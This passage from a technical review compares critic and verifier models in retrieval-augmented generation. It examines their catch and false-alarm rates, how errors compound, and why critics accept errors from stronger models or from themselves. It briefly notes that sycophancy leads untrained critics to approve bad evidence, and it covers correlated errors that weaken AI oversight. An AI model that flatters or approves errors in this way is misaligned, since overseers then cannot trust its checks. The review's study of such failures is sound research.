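The test used 5,000 questions from Natural Questions, which contains real search queries, and from HotpotQA, whose questions need two linked facts. The researchers injected noise at a rate of 45%, using both passages that resembled the question but lacked the answer and passages with falsified names, dates or places.

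| | No critic | GPT-4o-mini as critic | 1.7-billion-parameter critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routing F1 | – | 0.934 | 0.912 |
| Faithfulness | 0.44 | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| Delay added by the critic | – | 785 ms | 42 ms |
| Critic's cost per 10,000 questions | – | $3.00 | $0.06 |

Routing F1 combines the share of bad retrievals the critic catches with the share of flagged retrievals that were bad. By this measure the small critic is nearly as good as the larger one, at about a nineteenth of the delay and a fiftieth of the cost. This is good evidence that a lightweight critic can recognize this kind of noise, although Wu, Liang and colleagues do not report how they separated training questions from test questions.

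The jump in faithfulness from 0.44 to 0.86 is harder to interpret because the system without a critic also had no fallback search, so the comparison measures the combined effect of the critic and a second search. A fairer baseline would run the fallback for every question, or for a random share of them. If that also reached about 0.86, the critic would be reducing the number of searches rather than improving answers. The noise was in the first retrieval, and Wu, Liang and colleagues describe the fallback results as clean. A second search of the same collection would often return noisy results too.

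Yalavarthi's results suggest that the fallback may not help. The rebuilt system reached 54.4% overall accuracy without the fallback, and 53.2% when it also searched Wikipedia whenever the critic was uncertain. The 3-point gain over plain RAG may be partly due to the baseline reading only the top passage.

Tiny-Critic's fallback adds passages instead of replacing them, so a false alarm triggers an unnecessary search but discards no good evidence, and the breakage rate is probably low. The reported results seem to omit the time the fallback search takes, though. The delay before the first word of an answer is 450 ms without a critic and 492 ms with the small one. The critic itself takes exactly those extra 42 ms, which leaves no time for a search.

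Faithfulness also differs from accuracy because it measures whether an answer is grounded in the passages provided. An answer that repeats a falsified passage therefore scores well, while a correct answer from memory that contradicts the passage scores badly. Part of the fall to 0.44 could come from such correct answers, but the study has no accuracy scores to check this.

Even the amount of noise is unclear. Faithfulness was 0.89 without noise, so if 45% of the questions had received bad passages and the rest had been left alone, the average could not have fallen below 0.49. The reported average is lower, so either the noise affected more than 45% of the questions or the figures come from different conditions. The F1 score depends on how many retrievals were bad, and without that number it can't be converted into a catch rate and a false-alarm rate.

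Fine-tuning cut the critic's false-positive rate from 38.2% to 4.1%, but it isn't certain which error this counts. The F1 score treats a bad retrieval as the positive case, which would make a false positive a good retrieval that the critic rejected. Yet Wu, Liang and colleagues attribute the untrained model's false positives partly to sycophancy, a tendency to agree, which would more naturally lead it to approve bad retrievals. The untrained model therefore either triggered many needless searches or let many bad retrievals reach the generator, and fine-tuning made whichever error it was much less frequent.

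The paper presents the critic as a way to prevent cascades of errors, and estimates that this saves $1.20 in wasted tokens per 10,000 questions. But in the reported test, each question involved only one retrieval, one verdict and one answer, so there was no cascade to interrupt. A higher faithfulness score doesn't show that more answers were correct or that fewer errors spread.

### A critic that explains its verdict

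CRITIC-R1 acts later, once the generator has finished. Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CRITIC-R1*, trained a 3-billion-parameter model to read the whole attempt, including the reasoning, the search results and the answer, and to fill in four fields:

- **Verdict:** correct, incorrect or unsure.
- **Location:** the part of the attempt that went wrong, such as the reasoning, a particular passage or the final answer.
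- **Reason:** what the mistake was.
- **Fix:** what to do about it, such as which evidence to look for.

In the bridge example, a good critique would give the verdict "incorrect", point to the reasoning after the first search, explain that the page never names Vale as the designer, and suggest searching for who drew up the plans. The generator then gets its old attempt and the critique, with instructions to treat the critique as a hint that may be wrong and to solve the question from scratch.

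The critic was trained on 5,000 attempts at HotpotQA questions. A stronger language model that could see the reference answers wrote several critiques of each attempt, and its most common verdict became the label. After a short round of imitation to learn the format, the critic went through two stages of reinforcement learning, in which it wrote several critiques of the same attempt and learned from those that scored above the group's average.

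The first stage mainly rewards the right verdict and penalizes false alarms most heavily. The critic gains 0.7 points for passing a correct answer and 0.5 for flagging a wrong one. It loses 0.3 points for missing an error and 1.0 for a false alarm. With these values, the best policy is to flag an answer only when it has at least a 68% chance of being wrong. "Unsure" never has the highest expected score, although Xiao and colleagues intended the scheme to allow abstention. This fits their finding that training made both "incorrect" and "unsure" verdicts rarer.

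The second stage adds points for a location, reason and fix that match the stronger model's critique, but only when the critic's verdict is right. Without this condition, the critic could earn points for a plausible explanation of a mistake that wasn't there.

Xiao and colleagues tested the critic with a 7-billion-parameter version of Search-R1, a model trained to search while it reasons. Another language model judged whether the answers were correct.

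| Critic | HotpotQA accuracy | Natural Questions accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48.6% | 51.6% |
| Untrained | 46.8% | 48.4% |
| After the first stage | 48.8% | 53.3% |
| After both stages | 50.6% | 57.5% |

The untrained critic made the system worse on both sets. This directly supports the stronger version of Mishra and colleagues' claim, that a system can do worse with a critic than without one, though here the harm came after a single correction. The trained critic improved results on both sets and on three others, by 1.3 to 3.1 points. Of these sets, it had been trained only on HotpotQA.

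The 2-point gain on HotpotQA is not very secure. For comparison, Xiao and colleagues trained the generator itself further on the same annotated attempts. Two runs scored 49.6% and 51.4%, and their average of 50.5% is almost identical to the score with the trained critic. On Natural Questions the retrained generator averaged only 51.7%, so the critic's advantage there is much clearer. But word overlap between the given and reference answers rose by less than a point on Natural Questions, so even this gain depends on the scoring measure.

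**The harm and improvement rates.** The paper also reports that the fully trained critic had an improvement rate of 28.2% and a harm rate of 1.8% on HotpotQA, against 2.6% and 23.1% for the untrained one. These look like the fix and breakage rates that the mathematical models need, but no single denominator makes them fit the accuracy figures:

- If they were shares of all questions, the trained critic would have raised HotpotQA accuracy by 26 points, not 2.
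- If improvement were a share of the wrong answers and harm a share of the correct ones, the gain would be about 14 points. The same reading does fit the trained critic on Natural Questions, where it predicts 5.7 points and the actual gain was 5.9.
- If they were shares of the answers that the critic flagged, the predicted gain would be about 3 points on HotpotQA, which is close, but only 1.4 on Natural Questions.

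Xiao and colleagues also report that the system corrected 38.9% of the HotpotQA answers that were wrong at first, although the trained critic flagged only 16.7% of wrong answers. Both figures could be right if "unsure" verdicts also triggered revisions, but the paper doesn't make clear whether they did. It is safer not to use any of these figures as fix or breakage rates.

The catch and false-alarm rates are more trustworthy because, combined with the starting accuracy, they reproduce the critic's reported precision to within 4 points. On HotpotQA, training cut the false-alarm rate from 17.0% to 5.0%, but it also cut the catch rate from 30.1% to 16.7%. Discrimination, *c* − *f*, therefore fell slightly, from 0.13 to 0.12. However, the ratio of the catch rate to the false-alarm rate rose from 1.8 to 3.3, and in the revision model this ratio determines whether false alarms cancel the benefit.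 The trained critic still helps, even though it misses five errors in six, because it rarely flags a correct answer.

This doesn't explain the larger gain on Natural Questions, where the ratio only rose from 2.9 to 3.0. The content of the critiques probably mattered too, since the second training stage taught the critic to suggest better fixes. But the size of the gain is still puzzling. The critic flagged wrong answers on 8.5% of all questions, so the system would have had to fix at least 69% of them to gain 5.9 points. According to the paper, only 39.4% of revisions turned a wrong answer into a correct one.

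### Why untrained critics intervene too much

Other studies also find that prompted models flag too many correct answers, though not all do. In *RAG-Critic* (Dong, Jin and colleagues, 2025), general-purpose models judged 950 correct and 950 wrong RAG answers without the reference answers.

| Critic | Catch rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 89% | 53% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 86% | 42% |
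| GPT-4o | 78% | 22% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 43% | 5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 28% | 1% |
| RAG-Critic's own 3-billion-parameter model | 97% | 4% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet caught three times as many errors as Llama 3.1 8B, but it also flagged more than half of the correct answers. Its ratio of catches to false alarms was under 2, while Llama's was about 21. Llama could well be the better choice in a loop that revises every flagged answer, even though it seems almost useless as a critic. These models date from 2024, and newer ones may have different biases.

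The trained model's test scores probably overstate how well it works. Dong and colleagues created its training data and the test through the same process, and kept only test answers whose labels passed checks by both a model and a person. Those checks would have removed many of the ambiguous cases that a critic meets in practice.

False alarms also accumulate within a long answer if the critic checks one claim at a time. In *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mulakkayala, van Stein and Plaat, 2026), a prompted 32-billion-parameter model checked each claim in 916 answers that an earlier detector had flagged. Compared with human annotations, it caught 86% of the unsupported claims but flagged about 27% of the supported ones. Because supported claims were far more common, 60% of its flags were wrong.

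Answers in this set had between eight and nine claims on average. If false alarms were independent, over 90% of fully supported answers would contain at least one. The actual figure was a little lower, with the system editing 83.5% of the 176 answers in which human annotators had found nothing wrong. The critic's false alarms add up across claims in the same way that errors compound along a chain.

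How much unsupported content remains also depends on what the system does with flagged claims. According to one of the three language models that judged the results, 91% of the original answers contained unsupported content. Deleting the flagged claims reduced this to 65%, and rewriting them reduced it to 71%. The other two judges gave very different percentages but also ranked deletion ahead of rewriting. But deletion kept only 64% of the text, while rewriting kept 80%. Mulakkayala and colleagues did not measure whether the shorter answers were still useful.

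### Measuring what revision does to each answer

*Return or Revise?* (Kashani Motlagh, Gwinnup and colleagues, 2026) provides the cleanest measurements of how often revision corrects wrong answers and makes right ones wrong, because it graded every answer before and after revision. Llama 3.1 8B answered 25,870 questions from memory and was then asked to revise each answer using five passages retrieved for that question. The experiment was run with each of three search methods.

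With no critic, revision turned 9.3% to 13.4% of all answers from wrong to right, and 3.1% to 3.3% from right to wrong. Since 47% of the original answers were correct, revision fixed 18% to 26% of the wrong answers and broke 6% to 7% of the correct ones. Accuracy rose by 6 to 10 points. With better retrieval, revision fixed more wrong answers but did not break fewer correct ones. In one case, the model correctly named Anne Boleyn as the second wife of Henry VIII, then changed its answer to Anne of Cleves even though the top passage confirmed the original.

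A critic could at best prevent the 3% of revisions that are harmful. Kashani Motlagh and colleagues trained one to predict, before each revision, whether it would help or harm. It let through about 95% of the helpful revisions and blocked between 54% and 62% of the harmful ones, so accuracy was 1.1 to 1.3 points higher than when every answer was revised. This critic was as large as the generator, so the result doesn't show how well a lightweight critic would work.

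Using the model's stated confidence in its first answer to decide when to revise sent 85% to 93% of answers to revision and gained less than 0.1 point. A critic trained for the usual task of judging whether the first answer was correct gained 0.6 to 1.1 points. This was most of the benefit, though predicting the effect of the revision gained somewhat more.

The trained critic seems to have worked by checking whether the passages answered the question. When the researchers hid the passages from it during training and testing, or swapped in passages from another question, its gain fell to about 0.2 points.

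There are two reasons for caution about the critic's benefit. First, the critic helps less when the generator is better. With GPT-OSS-20B in place of Llama, revision damaged fewer correct answers, and the critic's gain fell to between 0.1 and 0.2 points. Second, revision may not be the best response to a doubtful answer. A system that chose between the original answer and a fresh one, written from the passages without access to the original, did about 2 points better than one that chose between the original and its revision. The fresh answers were less accurate on average, but they were more often right where the original was wrong. This is consistent with the retry model, in which a new attempt helps most when its errors are independent of the old ones.

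### Diagnosing an error before repairing it

The systems described so far respond to every flagged answer in much the same way. RAG-Critic and Doctor-RAG instead try to identify the kind of error first, then choose a repair to match.

In RAG-Critic, the small critic labels a wrong answer using a catalogue of error types, such as irrelevant passages or an incomplete response. A planning model then writes a short program built from five operations: search again, rewrite the question, split it into smaller questions, summarize a passage, and generate a new answer. If the critic judges the answer correct, the system keeps it unchanged.

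With Llama 3.1 8B as the generator, the scores below measure word overlap with the reference answers.

| | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain RAG | 38.3 | 55.3 | 35.2 |
| RAG-Critic without its critic model | 37.0 | 56.5 | 47.0 |
| Full RAG-Critic | 42.0 | 60.1 | 51.2 |

When Dong and colleagues removed the critic, nearly three quarters of the improvement on HotpotQA remained. That portion presumably came from the planner and the extra searches, which are especially useful for questions that need two linked facts. On the simpler Natural Questions, the system without its critic did slightly worse than plain RAG, so the critic accounted for the whole gain there. Comparing only the full system with plain RAG would have hidden this difference, the same problem as with Tiny-Critic's fallback.

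Doctor-RAG, from Jiao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Doctor-RAG*, works on agents that search several times, so it comes closer to the problem of compounding. Its diagnosis model reads a failed run, assigns one of four error types and finds the first step that went wrong. The system keeps everything before that step and repairs the rest:

- For a **format error**, where the answer is right in substance but worded differently from the reference, it rewrites the answer.
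- For a **reasoning error**, where the evidence was sufficient but the agent misused it, it reasons again from the same passages.
- For a **retriever error**, where a sensible query failed to find the evidence, it rephrases the query and fetches more passages.
- For a **search error**, where faulty reasoning led to a bad query, it makes a new plan and searches again.

Jiao and colleagues compared Doctor-RAG with rerunning the failed question. Across three agents and two language models, Doctor-RAG repaired between 12% and 23% of failures, and a plain rerun repaired between 7% and 17%. The rerun's repair rate was 43% to 84% of Doctor-RAG's, depending on the agent and model. A good part of the benefit therefore comes from retrying questions whose first answer is known to be wrong. About a quarter of Doctor-RAG's successful repairs only corrected the format of an answer that already had the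 right meaning.

Search errors are the ones that compound, because an early mistake produces the query for a later step. They made up 22% of the failures that Jiao and colleagues analyzed. They were also the hardest to diagnose (62% were labelled correctly, compared with 81% overall) and the hardest to repair (repairs succeeded only 13% of the time).

The way Doctor-RAG locates these errors may be part of the reason. It cuts the run at the first misdirected query and keeps the steps before it. In the bridge example, that query is "Edmund Vale engineer university", which stems from an earlier note wrongly naming Vale as the designer. The note would survive the cut, so the new plan could start from the same false premise. Going back one step further might work better on the errors that spread, but Jiao and colleagues did not test this.

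Doctor-RAG was also tested only on failed runs, which the researchers selected using the reference answers, so it had no chance to damage a correct answer. A deployed critic has no reference answers and would have to find the failures itself. If it caught 17% of them, as CRITIC-R1 did on HotpotQA, even a 22% repair rate would correct fewer than 4% of wrong answers. Zhang, Peng and Weng, in *Improving Retrieval-Augmented Generation without Taxonomy-based Error Categorization*, argue that most systems of this kind share this weakness because they assume that the critic's feedback is reliable and concentrate on planning the repair.

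### From one correction to a loop

Under the chain model, the trained critics here should slow compounding, while the untrained CRITIC-R1 critic should speed it up. Whether error would level off depends on how the rates change as the system keeps running.

The results from Kashani Motlagh and colleagues leave open how much repeated revision would help. With their first search method, the fix rate was 18% and the breakage rate 6%. If both stayed constant, repeated revision would raise accuracy from 47% to a stable level of about 73%. But the first revision raised it only to 54%, and further revisions using the same passages might add very little, since the model has already made most of the changes it would make based on them.

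Dong and colleagues ran RAG-Critic for a second round on four of their datasets. The first-round gain was a poor guide to later gains. With Llama 3.1 8B, the first round added between 1.4 and 7.5 points, and the second added between 0.3 and 0.9. With the 70-billion-parameter Llama, the second round lowered the score on Natural Questions slightly, from 45.4 to 44.8.

The timing of the critic's check also matters. CRITIC-R1, RAG-Critic and Doctor-RAG all examine a finished answer, by which time an early mistake may already have affected everything after it. Tiny-Critic checks the evidence before the generator uses it, when a critic has the best chance of stopping an error from spreading, but its test ended after one answer. An experiment on compounding would need to put this kind of check inside a run of several searches, give the versions with and without it the same fallback, and compare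 their share of wrong steps at each point in the run.

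## Measurements of which errors critics accept

Many small critics in RAG systems check an answer only against the retrieved text, so even a perfectly accurate one will accept an error that comes from that text. Suppose a collection's only document about the designer of the Kestrel Bridge is a newspaper article that wrongly credits Edmund Vale. The newspaper later printed a correction naming Ruth Amory, but the collection doesn't include it. The generator answers "Edmund Vale", and a groundedness checker accepts the answer because it matches the article.

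A groundedness checker works correctly when it accepts a wrong answer that the retrieved text supports, so making it more accurate would not catch these errors. If the retrieved text supports 30 of every 100 wrong answers, even a perfect checker can catch at most 70. The retrieved text may also include a document written to mislead, which both the generator and the critic receive.

Developers usually intend critics to check whether an answer is grounded in the retrieved passages, not whether it is factually true. *Sentence-Level Context Sensitivity as a Training-Free Detector of Unsupported Content* (2026) targets grounding because a RAG system is supposed to answer from those passages.

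Missing evidence can even raise an answer's faithfulness score. *Benchmarking Retrieval Strategies for Biomedical Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Bal and Puhan, 2026) tested GPT-4o-mini on 250 biomedical questions, using five search methods and also no documents. Faithfulness was about 0.90 with every search method and 0.978 without documents, because there was nothing for the answers to contradict. Relevance to the question fell from about 0.7 to 0.29. A stricter measure, like the one in *WinSyn* (2026), a pipeline for evaluating business question-answering systems, requires support for each claim and would have scored most of these answers much lower. System builders therefore need to know whether a checker requires evidence for each claim or only looks for contradictions.

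### Catch and false-alarm rates of small checkers

HalluGuard is an open reasoning model with 4 billion parameters that labels whether a claim is grounded in a given document. Bergeron, Buhnila and colleagues (2025) tested it on RAGTruth, a collection of answers by older language models in which people marked the unsupported parts. HalluGuard caught 984 of 1,266 unsupported claims (78%) and flagged 1,396 of 15,045 supported ones (9%).

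Those are good rates, but supported claims were so common that 59% of the flags were wrong. A system that revised every flagged claim and repaired half of the unsupported ones would fix 492 claims. It would do more harm than good if it also broke more than 35% of the supported claims it revised. The true false-alarm rate may be somewhat lower, though. According to *Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* (2026), RAGTruth's annotators missed many unsupported passages, so some of the flags counted as wrong were correct.

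Papers on these checkers often report only balanced accuracy, the average of the catch rate and the share of correct items passed. Readers can calculate discrimination from it (*J* = 2 × balanced accuracy − 1), but not the separate rates of catches and false alarms. On RAGTruth, HalluGuard and the 7-billion-parameter MiniCheck both score 84.0%, and IBM's 8-billion-parameter Granite Guardian scores 82.2%. The much larger GPT-4o scores 84.3%, so the small models do about as well on this task. Specialized training added little to HalluGuard, whose base model already scored 83.7%. Reasoning before the verdict mattered far more. Without it, HalluGuard's score fell by 21.8 points, which would reduce its discrimination from 0.68 to about 0.24. A checker trained from the start to give instant verdicts, like the one in Tiny-Critic, might lose less.

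Methods that need less compute do worse. One common approach converts the answer and the passages into lists of numbers (embeddings) and flags the answer if the two are not similar enough. *The Semantic Illusion* (Sinha, 2025) combined embedding similarity with an entailment classifier and set the threshold to catch about 95% of unsupported answers. The table gives the rates for this combination, two other methods and HalluGuard.

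| Checker | Test set | Catch rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embeddings and entailment | Natural Questions, with answers swapped between questions | 96% | 0% |
| Embeddings and entailment | RAGTruth | 95% | 88% |
| Embeddings and entailment | HaluEval, with wrong answers by ChatGPT | 95% | 100% |
| Several entailment models combined | HaluEval | 93% | 57% |
| GPT-4o-mini as judge | HaluEval | 67% | 7% |
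| HalluGuard (rates per claim) | RAGTruth | 78% | 9% |

The embedding method easily detects an answer to a different question, because the answer differs so much from the passage. It has more trouble with "Edmund Vale designed the Kestrel Bridge" when the passage says that his firm built it, because the two are so similar. Lowering the target catch rate doesn't solve the problem. On HaluEval, the method still flagged a larger share of the faithful answers (90%) than of the hallucinated ones (81%).

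HaluEval is also one of the easier test sets for other detectors. In *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026), all five detectors had F1 scores above 0.8 on it, and a fine-tuned one reached 0.996. On errors that arose naturally in RAG systems, none reached 0.7. Scores also fell by 0.09 to 0.23 when the context was longer than 5,000 characters. A retrieval loop can accumulate that much text after a few searches, so a checker tested on short passages may perform worse in later steps, when it has more errors from earlier steps to find.

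**Flawed reasoning behind correct answers.** Intermediate steps are also difficult for a critic to judge because a correct answer can rest on bad reasoning. In *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons*, Advani (2026) had three language models grade 10,734 reasoning traces from generators with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Of the traces that reached a correct answer, 50% to 69% contained substantially flawed reasoning, depending on the generator. The average for HotpotQA was 68%.

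A classifier with only about 300,000 parameters learned to predict these grades. It caught 87% of the flawed traces, and the other reported scores imply that it flagged about 15% of the sound ones. That is impressive for its size, but the scores measure agreement with the three models, not whether the traces were actually sound. A system that discarded every flagged trace would lose many correct answers. Discarding them might still be right if later steps depended on the reasoning, since a false intermediate conclusion can cause later errors even when the first answer is correct.

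### Stronger generators make errors that are harder to catch

To measure how often a critic accepts wrong answers, researchers need questions with known answers that they can hide from the critic, and mathematics has many of these. In *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots*, Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju had Qwen2.5 models of several sizes solve school mathematics problems. GPT-4o-mini then judged each solution without seeing the answer key. It accepted 12% of the wrong answers from the 0.5-billion-parameter model and 55% of those from the 14-billion-parameter model.

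The same critic's catch rate thus fell from 0.88 to 0.45 because the generator had improved. This drop can cancel much of the benefit of a better generator. For example, if an upgrade reduces wrong answers from 50% to 10% of all answers, but the critic's false acceptance rate rises from 12% to 55%, the wrong answers that get past the critic fall only from 6% to 5.5% of all answers.

The rates are uncertain because each estimate rests on only about 67 to 170 wrong answers. The largest, for the 14-billion-parameter generator, has a 95% interval of 0.44 to 0.66, which overlaps the intervals for the 7- and 32-billion-parameter generators. The data therefore show a rise followed by a plateau, not a peak. The small and large generators differ by far more than sampling error can explain, but some of the rise could still come from marking errors. If the automatic marking rejects a few correct answers,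 a good critic would accept them, and they would make up a larger share of a strong generator's supposed mistakes.

On harder problems, Rajput and colleagues kept a 7-billion-parameter generator and changed the critic. GPT-4o-mini accepted 42% of the wrong answers, while GPT-4.1 accepted about 5%. But GPT-4.1 escalated 46% of the questions to a more expensive model when only 39% of the answers were wrong. Together, these figures imply that it escalated about 15% of the correct answers.

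These estimates come from 200 questions, of which about 78 had wrong answers. A rate of 0.05 means the critic accepted about four of those wrong answers, and the 95% interval runs from 0.02 to 0.12. Another strong critic, GPT-5-mini, had a rate of 0.09, which is statistically indistinguishable from 0.05. Rajput and colleagues present the 46% as a failure because escalation was supposed to save money. The stronger critic is expensive, but catching 95% of wrong answers while flagging 15% of correct ones would be excellent for preventing errors from spreading.

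*Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a larger study, supports the main pattern. In it, 15 models judged one another's answers to questions in mathematics, general knowledge and verbal reasoning. The study compared how well critics caught errors on problems that every generator sometimes got wrong, so the result doesn't simply reflect strong generators failing only on hard problems. In mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong answers from Llama 3.1 8B, but only 17% of those from Qwen3-32B. The trend was similar in the other two subjects and for nearly all the critics.

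Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the form of the errors. Weak generators produce contradictions or obvious slips, while strong ones tend to make one early mistake and build on it consistently, so the later steps contain no inconsistency for the critic to detect. The Kestrel Bridge error has this form, because every step after the wrong name is sensible.

Critics also raised more false alarms on difficult problems. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of research on imperfect verifiers, cites a rejection rate of 49.0% for correct answers to the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% for the easiest. Zhou and colleagues found that critics often solve the problem themselves and compare answers. On hard problems, 39% of the critics' false alarms followed a mistake in the critic's own solution.

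A stronger critic helps most when it can solve the problem itself. GPT-4.1 could solve most of the hard mathematics problems that the 7-billion-parameter model got wrong. Zhou and colleagues found that replacing a 7-billion-parameter critic with GPT-4o made little difference on problems that most models could not solve, or when the generator was strong. To solve a retrieval problem, a critic must know the missing fact or be able to find it, and a larger critic that reads the same passages may be unable to do either.

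The pattern also appears in more capable models. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 checked solutions to very difficult mathematics problems, and all three detected Claude's errors more easily than those of the two stronger models. Han concludes that researchers should measure a critic on its own generator's errors, not on synthetic errors or those of other models. HalluGuard caught 78% of the errors in RAGTruth, but it may catch a smaller share of a newer generator's errors, because RAGTruth's answers come from models such as Llama 2 and GPT-4.

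### Models that accept their own mistakes

The simplest critic is the same model checking its own answer in a fresh context. *Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested six small open vision-language models, which read both images and text, on five sets of questions about medical images. After answering a question, each model received the image, the question and its answer, and judged whether the answer was correct. On average, the models accepted 71.0% of their wrong answers.

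Jin and colleagues had each of their six models judge wrong answers from all six, without knowing which model had written them. Every model was more likely to accept its own errors than those of other models, even after the analysis accounted for some critics being more lenient and some models' errors being more convincing. The odds ratios ranged from 2.32 to 8.53. A critic that accepts 60% of comparable errors by other models would accept 78% of its own at the lowest ratio and 93% at the highest.

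When the models answered again without seeing their first attempt, 79.0% of the new answers repeated the original error or were compatible with it. This suggests that bias from seeing the proposed answer does not fully explain why critics accept errors. Using agreement between the two attempts as the check led to about 90% false acceptance, which was worse than asking the model directly.

Another possibility is that the critic ignores the image. Jin and colleagues swapped each image for a similar one from the same dataset, and the critic still accepted 66.4% of the wrong answers and 70.4% of the correct answers that it had accepted before. This suggests that the image often had little effect on the verdict. The swap changed the verdict almost as often for correct answers as for wrong ones, so making the critic pay more attention to the image would not necessarily help.

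### Testing one distinguishing observation

Jin and colleagues then designed MirageCheck, a check that applies only to answers the critic has already accepted. It replaces the general question of whether an answer is right with a narrow question about the image. Suppose a model says a chest X-ray shows fluid around the left lung.

1. **Contrast.** In a fresh context, the model answers the original question again without seeing its first answer. If it now says that the fluid is around the right lung, it turns the disagreement into a neutral question, such as which lung has a blurred lower edge.
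2. **Measure.** Another fresh copy sees the image and this question, but neither answer. It records what it observes, and the system fixes that record before going on.
3. **Bind.** The model receives the record and both answers in random order, and decides which one the record supports. The system keeps its original acceptance only if the record supports the first answer.

The second attempt determines what to look for but does not count in judging the answer. This matters because second attempts often contain the same error as the first.

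MirageCheck reduced average false acceptance from about 73% to 39.5%. The 73% figure differs slightly from 71.0% because it comes from a separate comparison of methods. The best competing method reached 58.9%, which is 19.4 points higher than MirageCheck, although the paper's abstract gives the improvement as 14.6. On a subset of one dataset, false acceptance was 53% with all three of MirageCheck's stages and between 69% and 72% with any one removed.

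False alarms also rose sharply, however. The reported balanced accuracies imply that the rejection rate for correct answers went from about 16% to 38%:

| | Catch rate | False-alarm rate | *J* | Catches per false alarm, as a ratio of rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary self-check | 27% | 16% | 0.11 | 1.7 |
| MirageCheck | 60% | 38% | 0.22 | 1.6 |

Discrimination doubled, but the ratio of the catch rate to the false-alarm rate hardly changed. This ratio helps determine long-run accuracy in the revision model, so MirageCheck would bring the loop to its stable accuracy faster without raising it. It could still improve the outcome if the recorded observation also led to better revisions.

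If the system instead withholds rejected answers, the benefit is modest. About 41% of the models' initial answers were correct. At that accuracy and the average rates in the table, the share of accepted answers that are wrong would fall from about 55% to 48%, but the system would answer 49% of questions instead of 77%. On MedXpert-QA, the hardest of the five datasets for the critics, MirageCheck still separated right from wrong answers barely better than chance. The direction of the effect therefore supports distinguishing observations more than its size does.

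### When the generator and critic share a false premise

Shared errors can come from false information given to both the generator and the critic, as well as from a model's own habits. In *Verification Trap*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) created this situation in programming tasks by inserting one false statement into the task description, such as that an input list was sorted. They did not change the tests that determined whether a program was really correct. A model wrote 64 candidate programs, and a critic with the same false information wrote its own tests to choose among them.

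In one case, the chosen program treated every number after the first even one in a list as even. The critic's tests relied on the same false assumption and did not include a list in mixed order, which would have exposed the mistake. One of the other 63 programs was correct.

The false premise reduced the share of tasks for which the system chose a correct program. The drop ranged from 4 to 14 percentage points across 11 combinations of model and benchmark, partly because the generator wrote fewer correct programs. To isolate the critic's effect, He and colleagues kept the candidate programs fixed and removed the premise only from the critic's instructions. All three critics they tested then missed fewer of the available correct programs.

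The share of the critic's tests that could expose the false premise fell by 9.6 percentage points for a 7-billion-parameter model, 12.9 for a 14-billion-parameter one and 18.9 for a 32-billion-parameter one. Adding a true but irrelevant statement had little effect, so extra text alone did not cause the drop. The drop may be larger for larger models because they follow their instructions more closely, including the false ones.

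He and colleagues also compared fixes on one benchmark, using the smallest of these models. Having the same critic write more tests raised the success rate by 0.97 points, while generating more programs lowered it slightly. Giving the critic's tests less weight, or adding an auditor that didn't rely on the premise, raised it by 4.05 to 5.40 points. The largest gain was only about eight tasks, so the comparison is better evidence for the general principle than for any particular fix.

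In a retrieval loop, the false premise can be a note the model wrote itself. Once "designer: Edmund Vale" is in the working memory, a critic that receives the whole memory starts from the same assumption as the generator. The results of the code experiment suggest that the critic should judge the name from the question and the sources, without seeing the note.

### What makes a critic independent

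Running the same model in a fresh context with a new prompt gives little independence, since the medical models repeated their errors in 79% of fresh attempts. Using a different model as the critic helps more, since all six medical models were better at rejecting each other's errors than their own. A system should therefore probably use different models for generation and criticism.

Different models still share many errors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards. On one, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. On the other, which had more options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%. On this second leaderboard, a shared developer added about 7 points to the agreement and a shared architecture added about 8, so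 most of the agreement remained between models that had neither in common. Mistakes in the answer keys could explain some of the agreement, because two models that both gave the right answer would be counted as sharing an error.

More accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports the same trend with a different measure. This trend is a problem for checking because better generators and better critics would increasingly miss the same errors.

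Changing the type of critic may not be enough either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with decision models, which grade work against a rubric faster and more cheaply. Their errors were correlated, and combining the two kinds of judge brought only small gains. Some of the shared errors may reflect unstated conventions among the human raters.

Giving a model different evidence looks more promising. In Advani's experiments, giving small models correct reference passages substantially improved their reasoning on HotpotQA, while asking them to criticize or verify their own work made their reasoning worse in 78% of the settings tested. However, the researchers supplied the right passages, so this is the best case for retrieval. In the code experiment, just removing a false statement from the critic's input helped, with the same model. The verdict also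 has to depend on the new evidence. When Jin and colleagues removed the step that tied MirageCheck's verdict to the recorded observation, the check became worse than guessing.

A retrieval system could apply the same idea. For the Kestrel Bridge, a critic could search for who drew up the plans without naming a candidate in the query, and a reader who hadn't seen the generator's answer could extract the name from the results. The system would accept "Edmund Vale" only if the extracted name matched. This might well expose the original mistake, because the first collection contained the passage about Amory. It would fail with the collection that has only the mistaken newspaper article, since a second search would return the same article. Finding two web pages that copied the article wouldn't help either, because checking a fact independently requires sources that did not get the claim from the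 same place.

### How far these results apply to retrieval

None of the experiments on mathematics, images or code measured a retrieval loop, so their rates should not be used as estimates for one. In mathematics, the critic can solve the problem again because the problem contains all the information it needs, but a critic of factual answers can't work out a fact such as who designed a bridge. GPT-4.1's low rate of accepting wrong answers may therefore be hard to match without another search. The closest evidence comes from the knowledge questions in the study by Zhou and colleagues, where stronger generators also made errors that were harder to detect, although the models answered those questions from memory.

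The medical figures probably overstate how often critics accept errors in ordinary text. Jin and colleagues found that false acceptance was 22 to 34 points higher on medical image questions than on general ones, and their models were small and checked their own work. HalluGuard's false acceptance rate of 22% measures missed unsupported claims, not accepted falsehoods, so it doesn't confirm that text is easier.

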